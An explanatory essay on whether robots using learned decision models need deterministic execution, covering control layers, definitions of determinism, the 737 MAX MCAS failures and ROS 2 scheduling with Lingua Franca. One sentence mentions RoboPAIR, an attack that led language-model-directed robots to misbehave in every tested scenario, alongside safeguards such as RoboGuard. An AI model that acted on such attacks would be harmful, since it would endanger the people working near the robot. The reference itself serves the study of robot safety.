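# Deterministic and learned control in safety-critical robots

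## How a robot turns a decision into motion, and the claim in dispute

A robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. Most robots today repeat one job that engineers scripted in advance, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. A newer kind of robot makes decisions using a learned model, a neural network whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Learned models can cope with clutter and loosely worded instructions, but they also make mistakes that nobody can list beforehand. These mistakes matter most in a safety-critical robot, one whose failure can injure someone. Many engineers would let the learned model decide, so long as the software that moves the machine is deterministic,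 meaning roughly that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

One example is a warehouse robot directed by a learned model. The robot is a cart with a camera, a laser scanner and two drive wheels, each with its own electric motor. Someone tells it to take a bin to packing station 4. As it rolls down an aisle, a worker steps out from between the shelves and crosses its path, and the cart must not hit her.

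### From camera image to motor current

The instruction passes through several layers of software before current flows in a motor, and each layer repeats its calculation at its own rate. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same arrangement in the Apollo spacecraft, power grids and human movement, and consider it the best and arguably the only practical way to control a robot. They explain that a layer that plans far ahead has a large problem to solve, which takes a while, whereas the layer that keeps the machine stable has almost no time and can only evaluate a simple formula.

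*Task planning* is at the top. The software takes the camera image and the sentence about the bin and picks the next step, such as driving to the station, waiting or taking another aisle. In the warehouse robot, this is the learned part and the decision component, meaning the software that chooses what to do next. Planning rates vary between systems. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi Robot, which issues a new subtask about once a second, and Ground Slow, Move Fast, whose planner marks twice a second where to head in the camera image.

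*Motion planning* turns the step into a route, and then into a trajectory, which is a route with timings attached. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, recomputes the whole route once a second in the default set-up described in its *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*. Such planners usually use a simplified model of the machine, such as a point with a heading. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) treats this simplification as the basic difficulty of layered control, because a plan that respects the simplified model's limits may still require something the real machine cannot do. For example, a cart carrying a heavy bin may not be able to turn or brake as sharply as the plan requires.

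*Tracking control* compares the cart's position with the route and a map of nearby obstacles, then outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Nav2 runs this controller 20 times a second by default, according to its *Controller Server* documentation.

The *motor drive*, the electronics that power each motor, handles the remaining steps with nested control loops. Synapticon's *Cascaded position control* describes drives in which a speed loop runs 4,000 times a second and computes how much torque the motor should produce. A current loop inside it runs 16,000 times a second and converts that torque into voltage pulses for the motor's windings. A third loop, for position, matters more for a robot arm than for a wheel. Schneider Electric's *Control Loop* gives a current-loop cycle of 62.5 microseconds for a competing range of drives, so that loop also runs 16,000 times a second.

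The table lists these rates and how far the cart travels between updates at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. The rates come from different products, so they show orders of magnitude, not the design of any one machine.

| Layer | Output | Updates per second | Travel between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | The next step | about 1 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 m |
| Motion planning | A route | 1 | 1.5 m |
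| Tracking control | Forward and turning speed | 20 | 7.5 cm |
| Motor drive, speed loop | Torque | 4,000 | 0.4 mm |
| Motor drive, current loop | Voltage pulses | 16,000 | 0.1 mm |

If the worker steps out just after the planner updates the route, the cart travels a metre and a half before the next update. Either the faster layers protect her or the planner must already have left a wide margin.

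### Feedback, state estimates and learned controllers

Each layer works by feedback: it measures the result of its last command and uses the measurement to correct the next one. Suppose a wheel slips on a dusty patch and turns faster than the drive intended. Without feedback the error would simply persist. With it, the drive computes the error $e$, the wanted speed minus the measured speed, and sets the torque $u$ from it. Control engineers call the common formula PID control. At the $n$-th update, with a time $T$ between one update and the next, it is

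$$u_n=K_P\,e_n+K_I\,T\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j+K_D\,\frac{e_n-e_{n-1}}{T}$$

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants $K$ to suit the machine. The formula does not include the robot's weight or shape. Matni and colleagues argue that its close relatives work well on complicated machines because they run very fast and act only on the error. However, feedback at one level does not confirm that another level is correct. For example, wheel sensors can show that the cart followed its speed command, but not whether the aisle ahead is clear.

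For that the robot needs a state estimate, its computed picture of its own position and speed and of what surrounds it. No sensor delivers this picture whole, so the software predicts how things should have changed since the last moment and then corrects the prediction with new measurements. The tutorial AI Engineer's *Robotics* works through the simplest case. The prediction puts the robot at 0 metres, the sensor puts it at 2 metres, and each has a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 square metre. The corrected estimate is

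$$0+\frac{1}{1+1}(2-0)=1\ \text{metre},$$

with the variance halved to 0.5. A noisier sensor would pull the estimate less. The method depends on honest figures for the uncertainty, and if the model of the sensor is wrong, the software can arrive at an estimate that is both confident and false. There are also places the sensors do not reach. A laser scan stops at the first surface it meets, so the space behind the shelves is unknown, which is different from empty, and until she steps out that is where the worker is.

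In robotics, a policy is any rule for choosing actions. A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that developers fit to data or simulated trials. They may train it on recordings of people operating the robot, or reward good outcomes as it tries actions in simulation. A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs such a model with a separate reasoning model that makes the detailed plans.

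Models of this kind are slow because they are large. *UniFS* (2026) reports that they update 1 to 10 times a second when they work alone, far below what stable control in a changing environment typically requires. Developers compensate in two main ways: they have the model predict a sequence of actions, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next one, or they split the network into a slow part and a fast part. Qin and colleagues give the rates for two humanoid systems. In Helix, from the robot maker Figure, a vision-language model running 7 to 9 times a second guides a policy that runs 200 times a second. In GR00T N1, a reasoning module running 10 times a second feeds an action module that produces motions 120 times a second, and a conventional geometric calculation works out how the robot's joints should move to follow them.

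Robots differ in how much lies between the decision component and the motors. In the warehouse cart described so far, the learned model picks the next step and ordinary software does the rest. A manufacturer could instead install a model that outputs wheel speeds twenty times a second, which would leave much less between the learned part and the motors.

### Where randomness enters

Some of it comes from sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software around it commonly draws one at random. Some robot policies start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Conventional software also uses sampling. Rapidly exploring random trees, a well-known family of route planners dating from 1998, search for a path by trying random positions. Even with every neural network removed, the cart's planner might return a different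 route on a second run.

Training is random in another way. It usually starts with random numbers in the network, and developers often randomly vary friction, weight and sensor noise in simulation so that the controller does not depend on one exact setting. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce controllers that behave differently in the same aisle. This randomness ends when training stops. If the developers then freeze the network's numbers, the network is a fixed calculation, though it may be hard to read.

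Sensor readings are always noisy because light flickers, dust scatters the laser, and measurements arrive a little late. Even a cart running only hand-written software would not receive exactly the same input twice.

### The claim and its four premises

The claim is that a robot's decisions may be probabilistic but its execution must be deterministic. Execution here means the execution layer, which is everything between the chosen action and the motors. It includes any safety layer, the part that can block, change or replace a command to prevent harm. The claim has four premises.

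1. Engineers can make execution deterministic.
2. A deterministic layer keeps the robot safe whatever the decision component tells it to do. If the learned model orders the cart straight at the worker, the cart still does not hit her.
3. Engineers can verify such a layer to a standard that a learned one cannot meet.
4. The split between deciding and executing exists in real robots, and it costs little in speed or skill.

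One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a perfectly repeatable controller might still be unsafe, and a provably safe one might make the cart too slow to be worth buying. "Deterministic" can also describe a program's outputs, its timing or the machine's movement, and an argument that works for one sense may fail for another.

Rachman and colleagues call a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Even at one mistake per million movements, a single robot errs about every 100 days, and a fleet of 100 errs about once a day. Most of those mistakes would only leave a bin in the wrong place, but people worry about the one that involves a worker in the aisle. A layer that reliably stopped the cart would make the learned model's error rate matter much less to that worker's safety.

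Andrew Green made a blunt version of the claim in a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, titled *Why Probabilistic Safety Fails at Execution*. He is concerned with any irreversible act by a machine, such as moving physical parts, sending money or releasing software. He argues that small chances of error add up over many repetitions, and that retraining can change a model's answers without anyone noticing. He therefore wants each action checked beforehand against a single question: "Is this specific action permitted right now, exactly as written?" The answer must be yes or no, and anything missing or unclear counts as no. No learning takes place past that point, and the same request must always get the same answer, so that an auditor can repeat the check later and get an identical result.

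The check Green presented is his own product, a program named Orbit from his company, MNDe Systems. He ends the post by inviting readers to inspect it and say where it fails. Orbit does less than the post's title suggests. It compares a written description of one action with written rules. People must supply the rules, and other software must carry out the action.

Paul Golding, head of physical intelligence at the chip maker Analog Devices, offers a more graduated defence in an interview for EE World's *Why Physical AI needs more physics*. He argues that the less time there is to decide and the worse the consequences, the more deterministic the technology has to be. He divides a robot into three systems. System 0, nearest the hardware, is deterministic and runs in real time. System 1 combines sensor readings and handles reflexes such as balance. System 2 plans slowly, including how to cross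 a factory safely, and Golding accepts probabilistic reasoning there because its mistakes are recoverable. So a bad choice of route for the warehouse cart is tolerable only if a lower system catches the error before the cart reaches the worker.

Academic work supports the claim with more reservations. Safe-ROS, a research architecture, sets a separate safety system beside the robot's main controller. Qin and colleagues conclude that the check on which commands may reach the hardware is best placed outside the model. They cite RoboPAIR, an attack that got three robots directed by language models to misbehave in every scenario its designers tried. A check outside the model need not be deterministic, however. RoboGuard, one of the safeguards Qin and colleagues describe, checks the robot's plans against rules that a second, isolated model has derived.

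Figure takes the opposite approach and has put a neural network in the layer where Golding wants determinism. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026, a learned controller that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure and Golding both call this layer System 0, though their designs for it are opposite. Figure disputes the fourth premise, arguing that walking and handling objects constrain each other continuously, and that separate controllers stitched together are slow and brittle. NVIDIA raised a different objection when it announced its Halos safety platform for robots in June 2026. It wrote that traditional safety methods cannot work once robots leave their cages for unstructured spaces, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". This bears on the second premise, because a fixed rule about stopping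 for people is of little use if the robot cannot recognise a person.

Each of these four companies sells a product that fits its side of the argument, but some working robots don't fit neatly on either side. The humanoid in *HAF-VLA* (2026) uses a single vision-language-action model, which sends walking and waist commands to learned low-level controllers and arm, hand and head commands to ordinary position control.

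## What determinism means for a program, its timing and a moving machine

Green calls a check deterministic if the same request always gets the same answer, whereas Golding's System 0 must also respond in real time. A buyer of the warehouse cart might expect a third property, that the cart rolls the same way every time it receives the same command. A robot can have one of these properties and lack another.

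### Outputs, deadlines and movements

A program is functionally deterministic if it always gives the same outputs when it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. The starting state matters because a program's output can depend on stored values. For example, the PID formula in the cart's wheel drive adds up past errors, so the same current error produces more torque if the wheel has been running slow for a while.

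The order in which messages arrive can also change what a machine does. In *More Deterministic Software for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the computer scientist Edward Lee (2020) describes a device that is closed and armed and can receive two messages, "open" and "disarm". An aircraft door works roughly like this, since its escape slide inflates if someone opens the door while it is armed. If a network delay put "open" ahead of "disarm", the slide would inflate. Arrival times can matter too. Lohstroh (2021) counts the time tags on outside events as inputs, so an engineer who wants to replay a near miss in the aisle needs a record of when each laser scan arrived as well as what it contained.

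Deterministic timing means that every output arrives within a stated time bound. Haworth (2019), in *Time-domain determinism using modern SoCs*, distinguishes this from determinism in the data and calls variation in timing "jitter". Suppose the cart's software always answers a blocked aisle with a stop command, but on a busy day takes 400 milliseconds longer to send it. The command is the same, but at 1.5 metres a second the cart rolls 60 centimetres further. Conversely, a program that picks a random speed exactly every 50 milliseconds has deterministic timing, but it is useless for controlling the cart because the speeds are unpredictable.

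Tasks can meet their deadlines and still produce different results. In his 2015 paper *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee imagines one task that must switch a motor on within 21 milliseconds and another that must switch it off within 42. Both can meet their deadlines in either order, but the motor ends up running if the "on" task acts last and stopped if the "off" task does.

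In the third sense, determinism means that the machine makes the same physical motion whenever it receives the same command. The first sense doesn't guarantee this, because physical motion depends on when a command arrives as well as on its content. In Lee's example, two processors can both execute flight-control software correctly but with different timing, so the aircraft behaves differently. Manufacturers certify the processor together with the code, and according to Lee they stockpile enough processors for a whole production run, which may last 50 years.

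### Several possible outcomes, with or without odds

Nondeterministic and probabilistic models are different, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of his textbook on robot planning, treats the robot as playing a game against nature. In the nondeterministic case, the robot has a list of the things nature could do but otherwise has "no idea what nature will do". In the probabilistic case, it has also observed nature long enough to assign a probability to each.

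The two cases call for different decisions. Write $L(u,\theta)$ for the cost of the robot's action $u$ when nature does $\theta$. Without probabilities, a cautious robot picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad,

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \max_\theta\ L(u,\theta)$$

With probabilities $P(\theta)$ it can pick the action with the lowest average cost,

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,L(u,\theta)$$

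Suppose the cart is approaching a gap in the shelves and can brake in time whether or not it slows down first, so only time is at stake. Slowing down adds 2 seconds. Keeping its speed adds nothing if the gap is empty, and 30 seconds for an emergency stop if someone steps out. If the cart has no estimate of how likely that is, it compares 30 seconds with 2 and slows at every gap. If it has records of someone stepping out at one gap in 100, keeping its speed adds 0.3 seconds on average, so it does not slow down. Slowing down is the faster choice on average only when the chance is above one in 15.

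Nondeterminism without odds is not merely a planner's convenience. Norton (2006), in *The Dome*, describes a case in ordinary mechanics. A point mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome whose shape makes Newton's second law come out as $\ddot r=\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the distance from the top. The mass can stay put for ever, with $r=0$. It can equally well stay put until any moment $T$ and then slide off, with

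$$r=\frac{(t-T)^4}{144}$$

Both motions obey the law, which gives no probability for any particular $T$ or direction, so the dome is a clear example of several possible outcomes without probabilities. Warehouses don't contain such domes, and Norton suggests that cases of this kind are exceptions among systems with finitely many parts.

### A frozen network is a fixed function

By the first definition, the learned model that directs the cart can be deterministic, since a network with frozen numbers is a fixed function. A network with a single neuron might set the speed $v$, in metres a second, from the distance $d$ in metres to the nearest obstacle:

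$$v=\max(0,\ 0.5d-0.4)$$

At 2 metres the answer is always 0.6. A large network does the same kind of arithmetic billions of times, and it gives the same output for the same image, provided the hardware performs the sums in the same order.

A decision component that uses sampling can still be functionally deterministic. The random draw that follows the network's calculation usually comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. If the developers fix the seed and everything else about the run, the draw comes out the same every time. This doesn't make the component's decisions any better. If one seed in a thousand sends the cart down the wrong aisle and the developers happen to have fixed that one, the cart goes down the wrong aisle on every run.

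So functional determinism does not separate learned software from hand-written software, and an objection to learned controllers must rest on something else. Lee (2024) points out in *Certainty or Intelligence* that AI systems run on ordinary algorithms, but that an explanation made of billions of arithmetic operations does not help a person judge whether an output is justified. The problem is that nobody can tell by reading the network what it will do with an image it has not seen.

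### Predictable is something else

A simple, public rule with no randomness can still be useless for forecasting. For example, the rule $x'=4x(1-x)$ turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. The table shows its results from two starting points that differ by 0.0001.

| Step | Started at 0.3000 | Started at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
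| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 11 | 0.1661 | 0.0381 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |

After eight steps the two runs still look alike, but after twelve they no longer resemble each other. The gap roughly doubles per step on average, so knowing the starting value a million times more precisely would delay the divergence by only about 20 steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. In *Deterministic Chaos in a Model of Discrete Manufacturing*, Bartholdi, Eisenstein and Lim (2009) modelled a production line with no randomness in it and found that the times between finished products could be effectively random. The philosopher Patrick Suppes makes the separation of determinism from predictability a central theme of *The transcendental character of determinism*, using the motion of three bodies under gravity as his example.

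A random process can also be predictable in aggregate. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will almost certainly fall between 48% and 52%.

Because the cart's sensor readings are always noisy, a guarantee that identical images produce identical commands will hardly ever apply. The worker would care more about whether two nearly identical images of her produce nearly identical commands, and a deterministic function may not do this.

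### Correct, verified and safe

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires. It is verified if someone has shown, by proof or another accepted method, that it has a stated property. The cart is safe if it does not injure anyone, or does so rarely enough to be acceptable. Determinism alone guarantees none of these, since a deterministic speed controller with a plus sign in place of a minus sign makes the same mistake every time.

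Boeing, for example, fitted the 737 MAX with a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air grew too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS repeated the push until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another faulty reading set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

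MCAS contained no neural network and drew no random numbers. Given those readings, it would command the same movements in every replay, and in that narrow sense it worked as designed. The fault was in the design, which relied on one sensor and let the program act repeatedly. Boeing's revised version is no more deterministic, but it compares both sensors, stays inactive if they disagree too much, and acts only once each time the angle rises.

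Verification doesn't require deterministic execution. Lee notes that model checking, which searches through everything a model can do, handles nondeterministic models easily. These models are often smaller than deterministic ones because one loose description can cover many behaviours, so a safety property may be provable on the nondeterministic model but impractical to prove on the deterministic one. If engineers prove that the cart stops for every order in which its messages could arrive, they don't need to know which order will occur.

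Determinism helps with testing. If a program has exactly one right output for a given input, one run can show whether the program handles that input correctly. Lee contrasts this with the engine software that investigators examined after reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Its concurrent tasks shared variables without protection, so the same inputs could lead to more behaviours than anyone could test. Investigators found no conclusive evidence that this caused any accident. Determinism also makes faults easier to recognise, since any departure from the one expected behaviour is a fault.

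### Lee's argument that determinism belongs to models

Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models rather than physical machines, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on what one counts as its inputs and behaviour.

He credits the idea to the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. When an engineer says that a cart is stable, they have usually analysed an equation that describes the cart, and stability is a property of that equation. A program is a model in the same sense. It describes what electrons in a chip should do, but leaves out that the chip takes time, uses energy and fails if submerged in seawater. The program has exactly one behaviour for a given input. The chip nearly always matches it, but a stray particle can flip a bit in memory and make the chip behave differently.

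The survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) instead treats determinism as an attribute of the system itself, and gives the example of a button that turns a light on when it is off. But this is only true if the bulb works and the power is on, and someone who adds those conditions has begun to describe a model. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) comes close to Lee's position. It holds that a modeller can build both a deterministic and a probabilistic model of the same physical system, except when the system is so small that physics itself limits determinism, and a warehouse cart is far too large for that exception to apply.

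Lee lists safety among the properties that belong to models. One could object that this argument proves too much, since whether the cart hits the worker doesn't depend on anyone's model. I think Lee could fairly reply that the argument is about claims made in advance.

A guarantee that the cart will not hit anyone depends on a model of its brakes, the floor and the people around it, and is only as reliable as that model is accurate for the actual warehouse.

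Lee (2016), in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, asks whether engineers can build machines whose behaviour matches a deterministic model with high probability, rather than concluding that they should give up on determinism. He asks this because a scientist who finds a mismatch between model and machine blames the model, whereas an engineer blames the machine and fixes it. Digital chips clearly meet this standard, since they perform billions of operations a second for years without an error, but it is much less clear that a rubber wheel on dusty concrete can. Green's post contrasts probabilistic safety with deterministic execution, but on Lee's account a claim that any physical machine executes deterministically is also a claim about how often it will do so.

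### Three balls and a gap in the models

Lee also argues that deterministic models run out, even on paper. Lee (2014), in *Constructive Models of Discrete and Continuous Physical Phenomena*, considers three balls in a line on a frictionless surface. The middle one is at rest and the outer two roll towards it from either side. If they arrive at different times, Newton's laws give a single result. If they arrive at exactly the same time, one can treat the left collision as coming first or the right one. With equal masses the choice makes no difference. Lee used masses of 0.2, 1 and 5 kilograms, and then it does. If the outer balls each arrive at 1 metre a second and no energy is lost, all three end up moving left, at these speeds in metres a second:

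| Order of collisions | Left ball, 0.2 kg | Middle ball, 1 kg | Right ball, 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 2.70 | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| Right first | 3.44 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Both rows conserve momentum and energy, so those laws allow either outcome. If the left ball arrives slightly early, the outcome is the first row, however small its lead, and if the right ball arrives early, it is the second. When the lead is zero, both are allowed. Lee therefore calls the set of deterministic models incomplete, because a sequence of them can approach a model that is not deterministic, just as the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. He states the result for any set of deterministic models rich enough to include Newton's laws and sudden events such as collisions.

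Real balls squash and spring back, so a model can replace sudden collisions with springs. Lee argues that such a model is deterministic but chaotic, so uncertainty returns as sensitivity to tiny differences. A more detailed model also requires more measurements, and Lee doubts that a robot's designer could say how sound travels through a steel arm of a particular shape, at various temperatures, as the robot ages.

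The result matters in practice because near-ties are common in robotics, even though exact ties are rare. When a two-fingered gripper closes on a bin, one finger touches slightly before the other, and which finger touches first determines which way the bin turns. A difference of a few hundredths of a millimetre can change the direction.

### Why the same command moves a robot differently

Friction is the most familiar cause. A joint needs more force to start moving than to keep moving, so a slow motion may stick and then jump. Gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth, so when a motor reverses it turns a little before the joint follows. Parts also wear. If a cart's 200-millimetre wheel loses one millimetre of diameter, it covers 0.5% less ground per turn, and a ten-metre drive measured in wheel turns ends 5 centimetres short. Sensor noise also contributes, because feedback makes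 wrong corrections when the measurements are wrong.

Makers of industrial arms measure the combined effect with a test from the international standard ISO 9283. The arm returns to the same commanded position 30 times, always from the same direction, and an instrument records where it actually ends up. If $l_j$ is the distance of the $j$-th end point from the average of all 30, the position repeatability is

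$$RP=\bar l+3S_l$$

where $\bar l$ is the mean of those distances and $S_l$ their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Typical published figures for industrial arms run from about 0.02 to 0.1 millimetres, around the thickness of a human hair. That is close enough to sameness for most purposes, and it explains why a factory engineer may feel that robots simply are deterministic.

The repeatability figure leaves out most of the backlash because the arm approaches the point from the same direction each time. The figure is the mean plus three standard deviations, so an occasional return may exceed it. Repeatability also differs from accuracy, which is the distance between the average end point and the commanded position. An uncalibrated arm that repeats to 0.05 millimetres may be a millimetre or more off target. Like the controller with the wrong sign, it makes nearly the same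 error every time.

The test also takes place in free air, where a small error stays small. During contact, a small error can make two runs diverge. A peg that arrives 0.1 millimetres to the left, for example, may catch the rim of a hole instead of sliding in. Forces vary too. If the arm and the part together have a stiffness of 500 newtons per millimetre, an error of 0.1 millimetres produces a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. Parts also differ from one another, which the arm's repeatability doesn't capture. A robot that unpacks mixed bins therefore gets far less consistent results from its hardware than one that welds identical car doors.

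### A bound in place of sameness

Feedback can't make two runs identical, but it can keep both of them close to the intended path. Let $e$ be the cart's sideways distance from its line in millimetres, and $e'$ the distance one update later. Suppose that the controller removes a fifth of the error at each update and the floor adds a disturbance $w$ of at most 0.2 millimetres in either direction:

$$e'=0.8e+w,\qquad |w|\le 0.2$$

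After $n$ updates, the starting error has shrunk by a factor of 0.8 each time, and so has each earlier disturbance. In the worst case all the disturbances push the same way, which gives

$$|e_n|\le 0.8^n|e_0|+0.2\left(1+0.8+\dots+0.8^{\,n-1}\right)=0.8^n|e_0|+\left(1-0.8^n\right)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches 1, so the error settles within 1 millimetre. A cart that starts 5 millimetres off its line is within 1.05 millimetres of it after 20 updates, which take one second at Nav2's default rate. A cart that starts within 1 millimetre of the line stays that close.

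Two runs can still end up 2 millimetres apart, each within its bound, if the floor always pushes one cart left and the other right. But a difference in starting position shrinks by a fifth at each step, whereas a small difference roughly doubled at each step of $x'=4x(1-x)$.

The derivation requires a true limit on the disturbance, but it does not require the controller to be functionally deterministic. If a learned controller adds its own random disturbance of up to 0.05 millimetres per update, the total disturbance is at most 0.25 millimetres, and the error settles within $0.25/0.2=1.25$ millimetres. The randomness widens the band but does not remove it.

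That requirement is hard to meet. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a sonar that measures the distance to a wall. Its data sheet may suggest a limit on the error, but occasionally the echo never returns and the sonar reports an infinite distance. An engineer must either include such readings in the bound and treat the sensor as useless, or leave them out and accept a guarantee that fails in practice.

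The alternative is to give large disturbances small probabilities. If $w$ follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, the error has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.8^2}\approx 0.17$ millimetres, so 1 millimetre is about six standard deviations. The cart would be outside the band at about one update in 500 million, or about once every ten months of continuous driving. This is no longer a bound, and it depends on the normal distribution holding for very rare events, which it would not do if the cart drove over a patch of spilled oil.

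### Whether the claim survives the change of word

Replacing "deterministic" with "bounded" gives a claim that decisions may be probabilistic as long as execution is bounded. This changes little for timing and motion, because deterministic timing was always a bound and a real machine's motion could never be more than bounded. Only the first sense of determinism, that of the program, is lost. This matters to Green, whose auditor must be able to repeat a check and get an identical answer, and to anyone who needs to reproduce a fault. It matters much less to the worker, who needs the cart to stop before it reaches her, even if it stops at a different spot each time.

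The new wording also fits Lee's recommendations for AI. One of his suggestions is to limit the actions an AI can take, as flight-envelope protection limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do. He does not propose making the AI deterministic, although he has argued for deterministic models throughout his career.

However, the bound has to be on the right quantity. Each MCAS activation could move the aircraft's stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees, but repeated activations added up. A cart that stays within a millimetre of its line can still hit someone standing on that line. Protecting that person requires a bound on stopping distance, which depends on the floor. A cart moving at 1.5 metres per second stops in 0.56 metres if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and in 1.13 metres if dust halves that deceleration.

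Both learned and hand-written software can be "bounded" or unbounded. A few lines of code can cap the speed that a neural network commands, and a hand-written controller can lack any useful bound. The third premise, about verification, must therefore depend on how easily engineers can prove a bound for each kind of software.

Worst-case bounds ignore how likely the worst case is, which can make a robot too cautious. LaValle describes a friend who offers 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. Someone who considers only the worst case takes the 1 euro, however rich and reliable the friend is. A cart that plans this way for the space behind the shelves must assume that someone is about to step out of every gap, so it moves very slowly along the whole aisle.

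## Whether robot software can be made to run deterministically

The first premise was that engineers can make robot software run deterministically. Its behavior can vary with the order in which its parts run, the time they take and the way the hardware rounds numbers. Engineers can fix all of these, but the fixes usually make the software slower.

### Why the same messages can produce different plans

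Many robots, including those that use the Nav2 navigation package, run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. It runs on top of an ordinary operating system and passes messages between programs. A ROS 2 system consists of *nodes*, such as one for the laser scanner and one for the planner. Each node contains *callbacks*, functions that run when a timer fires or a message arrives. A scheduler called an executor chooses which ready callback runs next. If two messages reach a node at almost the same moment, the executor starts with the one that arrived first, and the order of arrival can depend on how busy the processor and the network are.

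Suppose two nodes in the cart process each laser scan. One calculates the cart's position, the other calculates the obstacles' positions relative to the cart, and the planner combines the two. The planner places the obstacles correctly if the cart's position arrives before the obstacle positions. Otherwise, it uses the cart's position from the previous scan, and at ten scans a second and 1.5 metres a second, everything on the map is 15 centimetres out. Each node may be functionally deterministic, but ROS 2 does not fix the order in which messages reach it.

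*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two related problems. Data that takes parallel routes through several nodes can arrive in either order, and two timers with the same period can be offset by an amount that depends on when their nodes started. The paper attributes both problems to ROS 2 scheduling work by physical time. It also cites an earlier study of Autoware.Auto, a self-driving system built on ROS 2. If that system processed "reverse" before it had carried out "stop", the car could try to reverse at high speed.

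### Logical time and what it costs

Lingua Franca is a language for coordinating programs by *logical time*. Every event has a tag, which consists of a timestamp and a counter that separates events with the same timestamp. The software handles events in tag order, regardless of when they physically arrive. If two events with the same tag reach one component, it runs its callbacks in the order they appear in the program.

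A scan in the cart might have a logical time of $t$. The designer gives each connection between nodes a logical delay of 1 millisecond, so the position and obstacle nodes both receive the scan at $t+1$, and the planner receives both results at $t+2$. The program lists the position callback first, so the planner always handles the position result first, even if the obstacle result physically arrived sooner.

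Teper and colleagues built a tool that applies this to existing ROS 2 software. It reads the source code and launch files, extracts a graph of nodes, callbacks and connections, and generates a Lingua Franca program that calls the original callbacks unchanged. The data still travels through ROS 2, and Lingua Franca adds only small dummy events to control the order in which the callbacks run.

The researchers tested Lingua Franca on the Autoware reference system, a benchmark that imitates a self-driving car's software with 24 nodes and 23 message channels. Each callback does about 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic in place of real work. They ran the benchmark 20 times for 60 seconds on a desktop computer, with and without Lingua Franca, and measured the delay from a laser scan to the resulting control signal. They also compared the order in which callbacks ran in the planning node, which has 15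 possible pairs of callbacks.

| | Default ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose order shifted by over 10 percentage points between runs | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average delay in each run, after start-up | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest delay, after start-up | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest delay, including start-up | 1,455 ms | 102.1 ms |

In three of the pairs, the callback that nearly always came first in one run nearly always came second in another. Lingua Franca removed this variation, but its average delay was longer than in any default run. With Lingua Franca, a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel about 15 centimetres between scan and response on every run, whereas with default ROS 2 the average would range from 4 millimetres to 13 centimetres, depending on how the nodes started up.

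The longest delay after start-up is almost the same, so a design that already allows for the worst case is hardly affected. Some of the extra delay comes from the timer settings. Two timers fire together every 100 milliseconds, so each scan just misses one planning cycle and waits for the next. Lingua Franca lets the designer set the offset between the timers, and a better offset should shorten the wait. Teper and colleagues call the overhead of the dummy events negligible, but they report no measurements of processor load.

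A second experiment shows the trade-off between speed and consistency more directly. Two parallel nodes each took a random time of up to 10 milliseconds, and a fourth node waited for both. By default, one node's result arrived before the other's 49% of the time. Lingua Franca fixed the order at every logical delay tested. With no logical delay, the median time from start to finish was about 10 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 milliseconds. With a total logical delay of 20 milliseconds or more, the standard deviation fell below 0.1 milliseconds because the delay left enough time to absorb the variation in the nodes' run times. However, the median rose to about 27 milliseconds when the total logical delay was 25 milliseconds.

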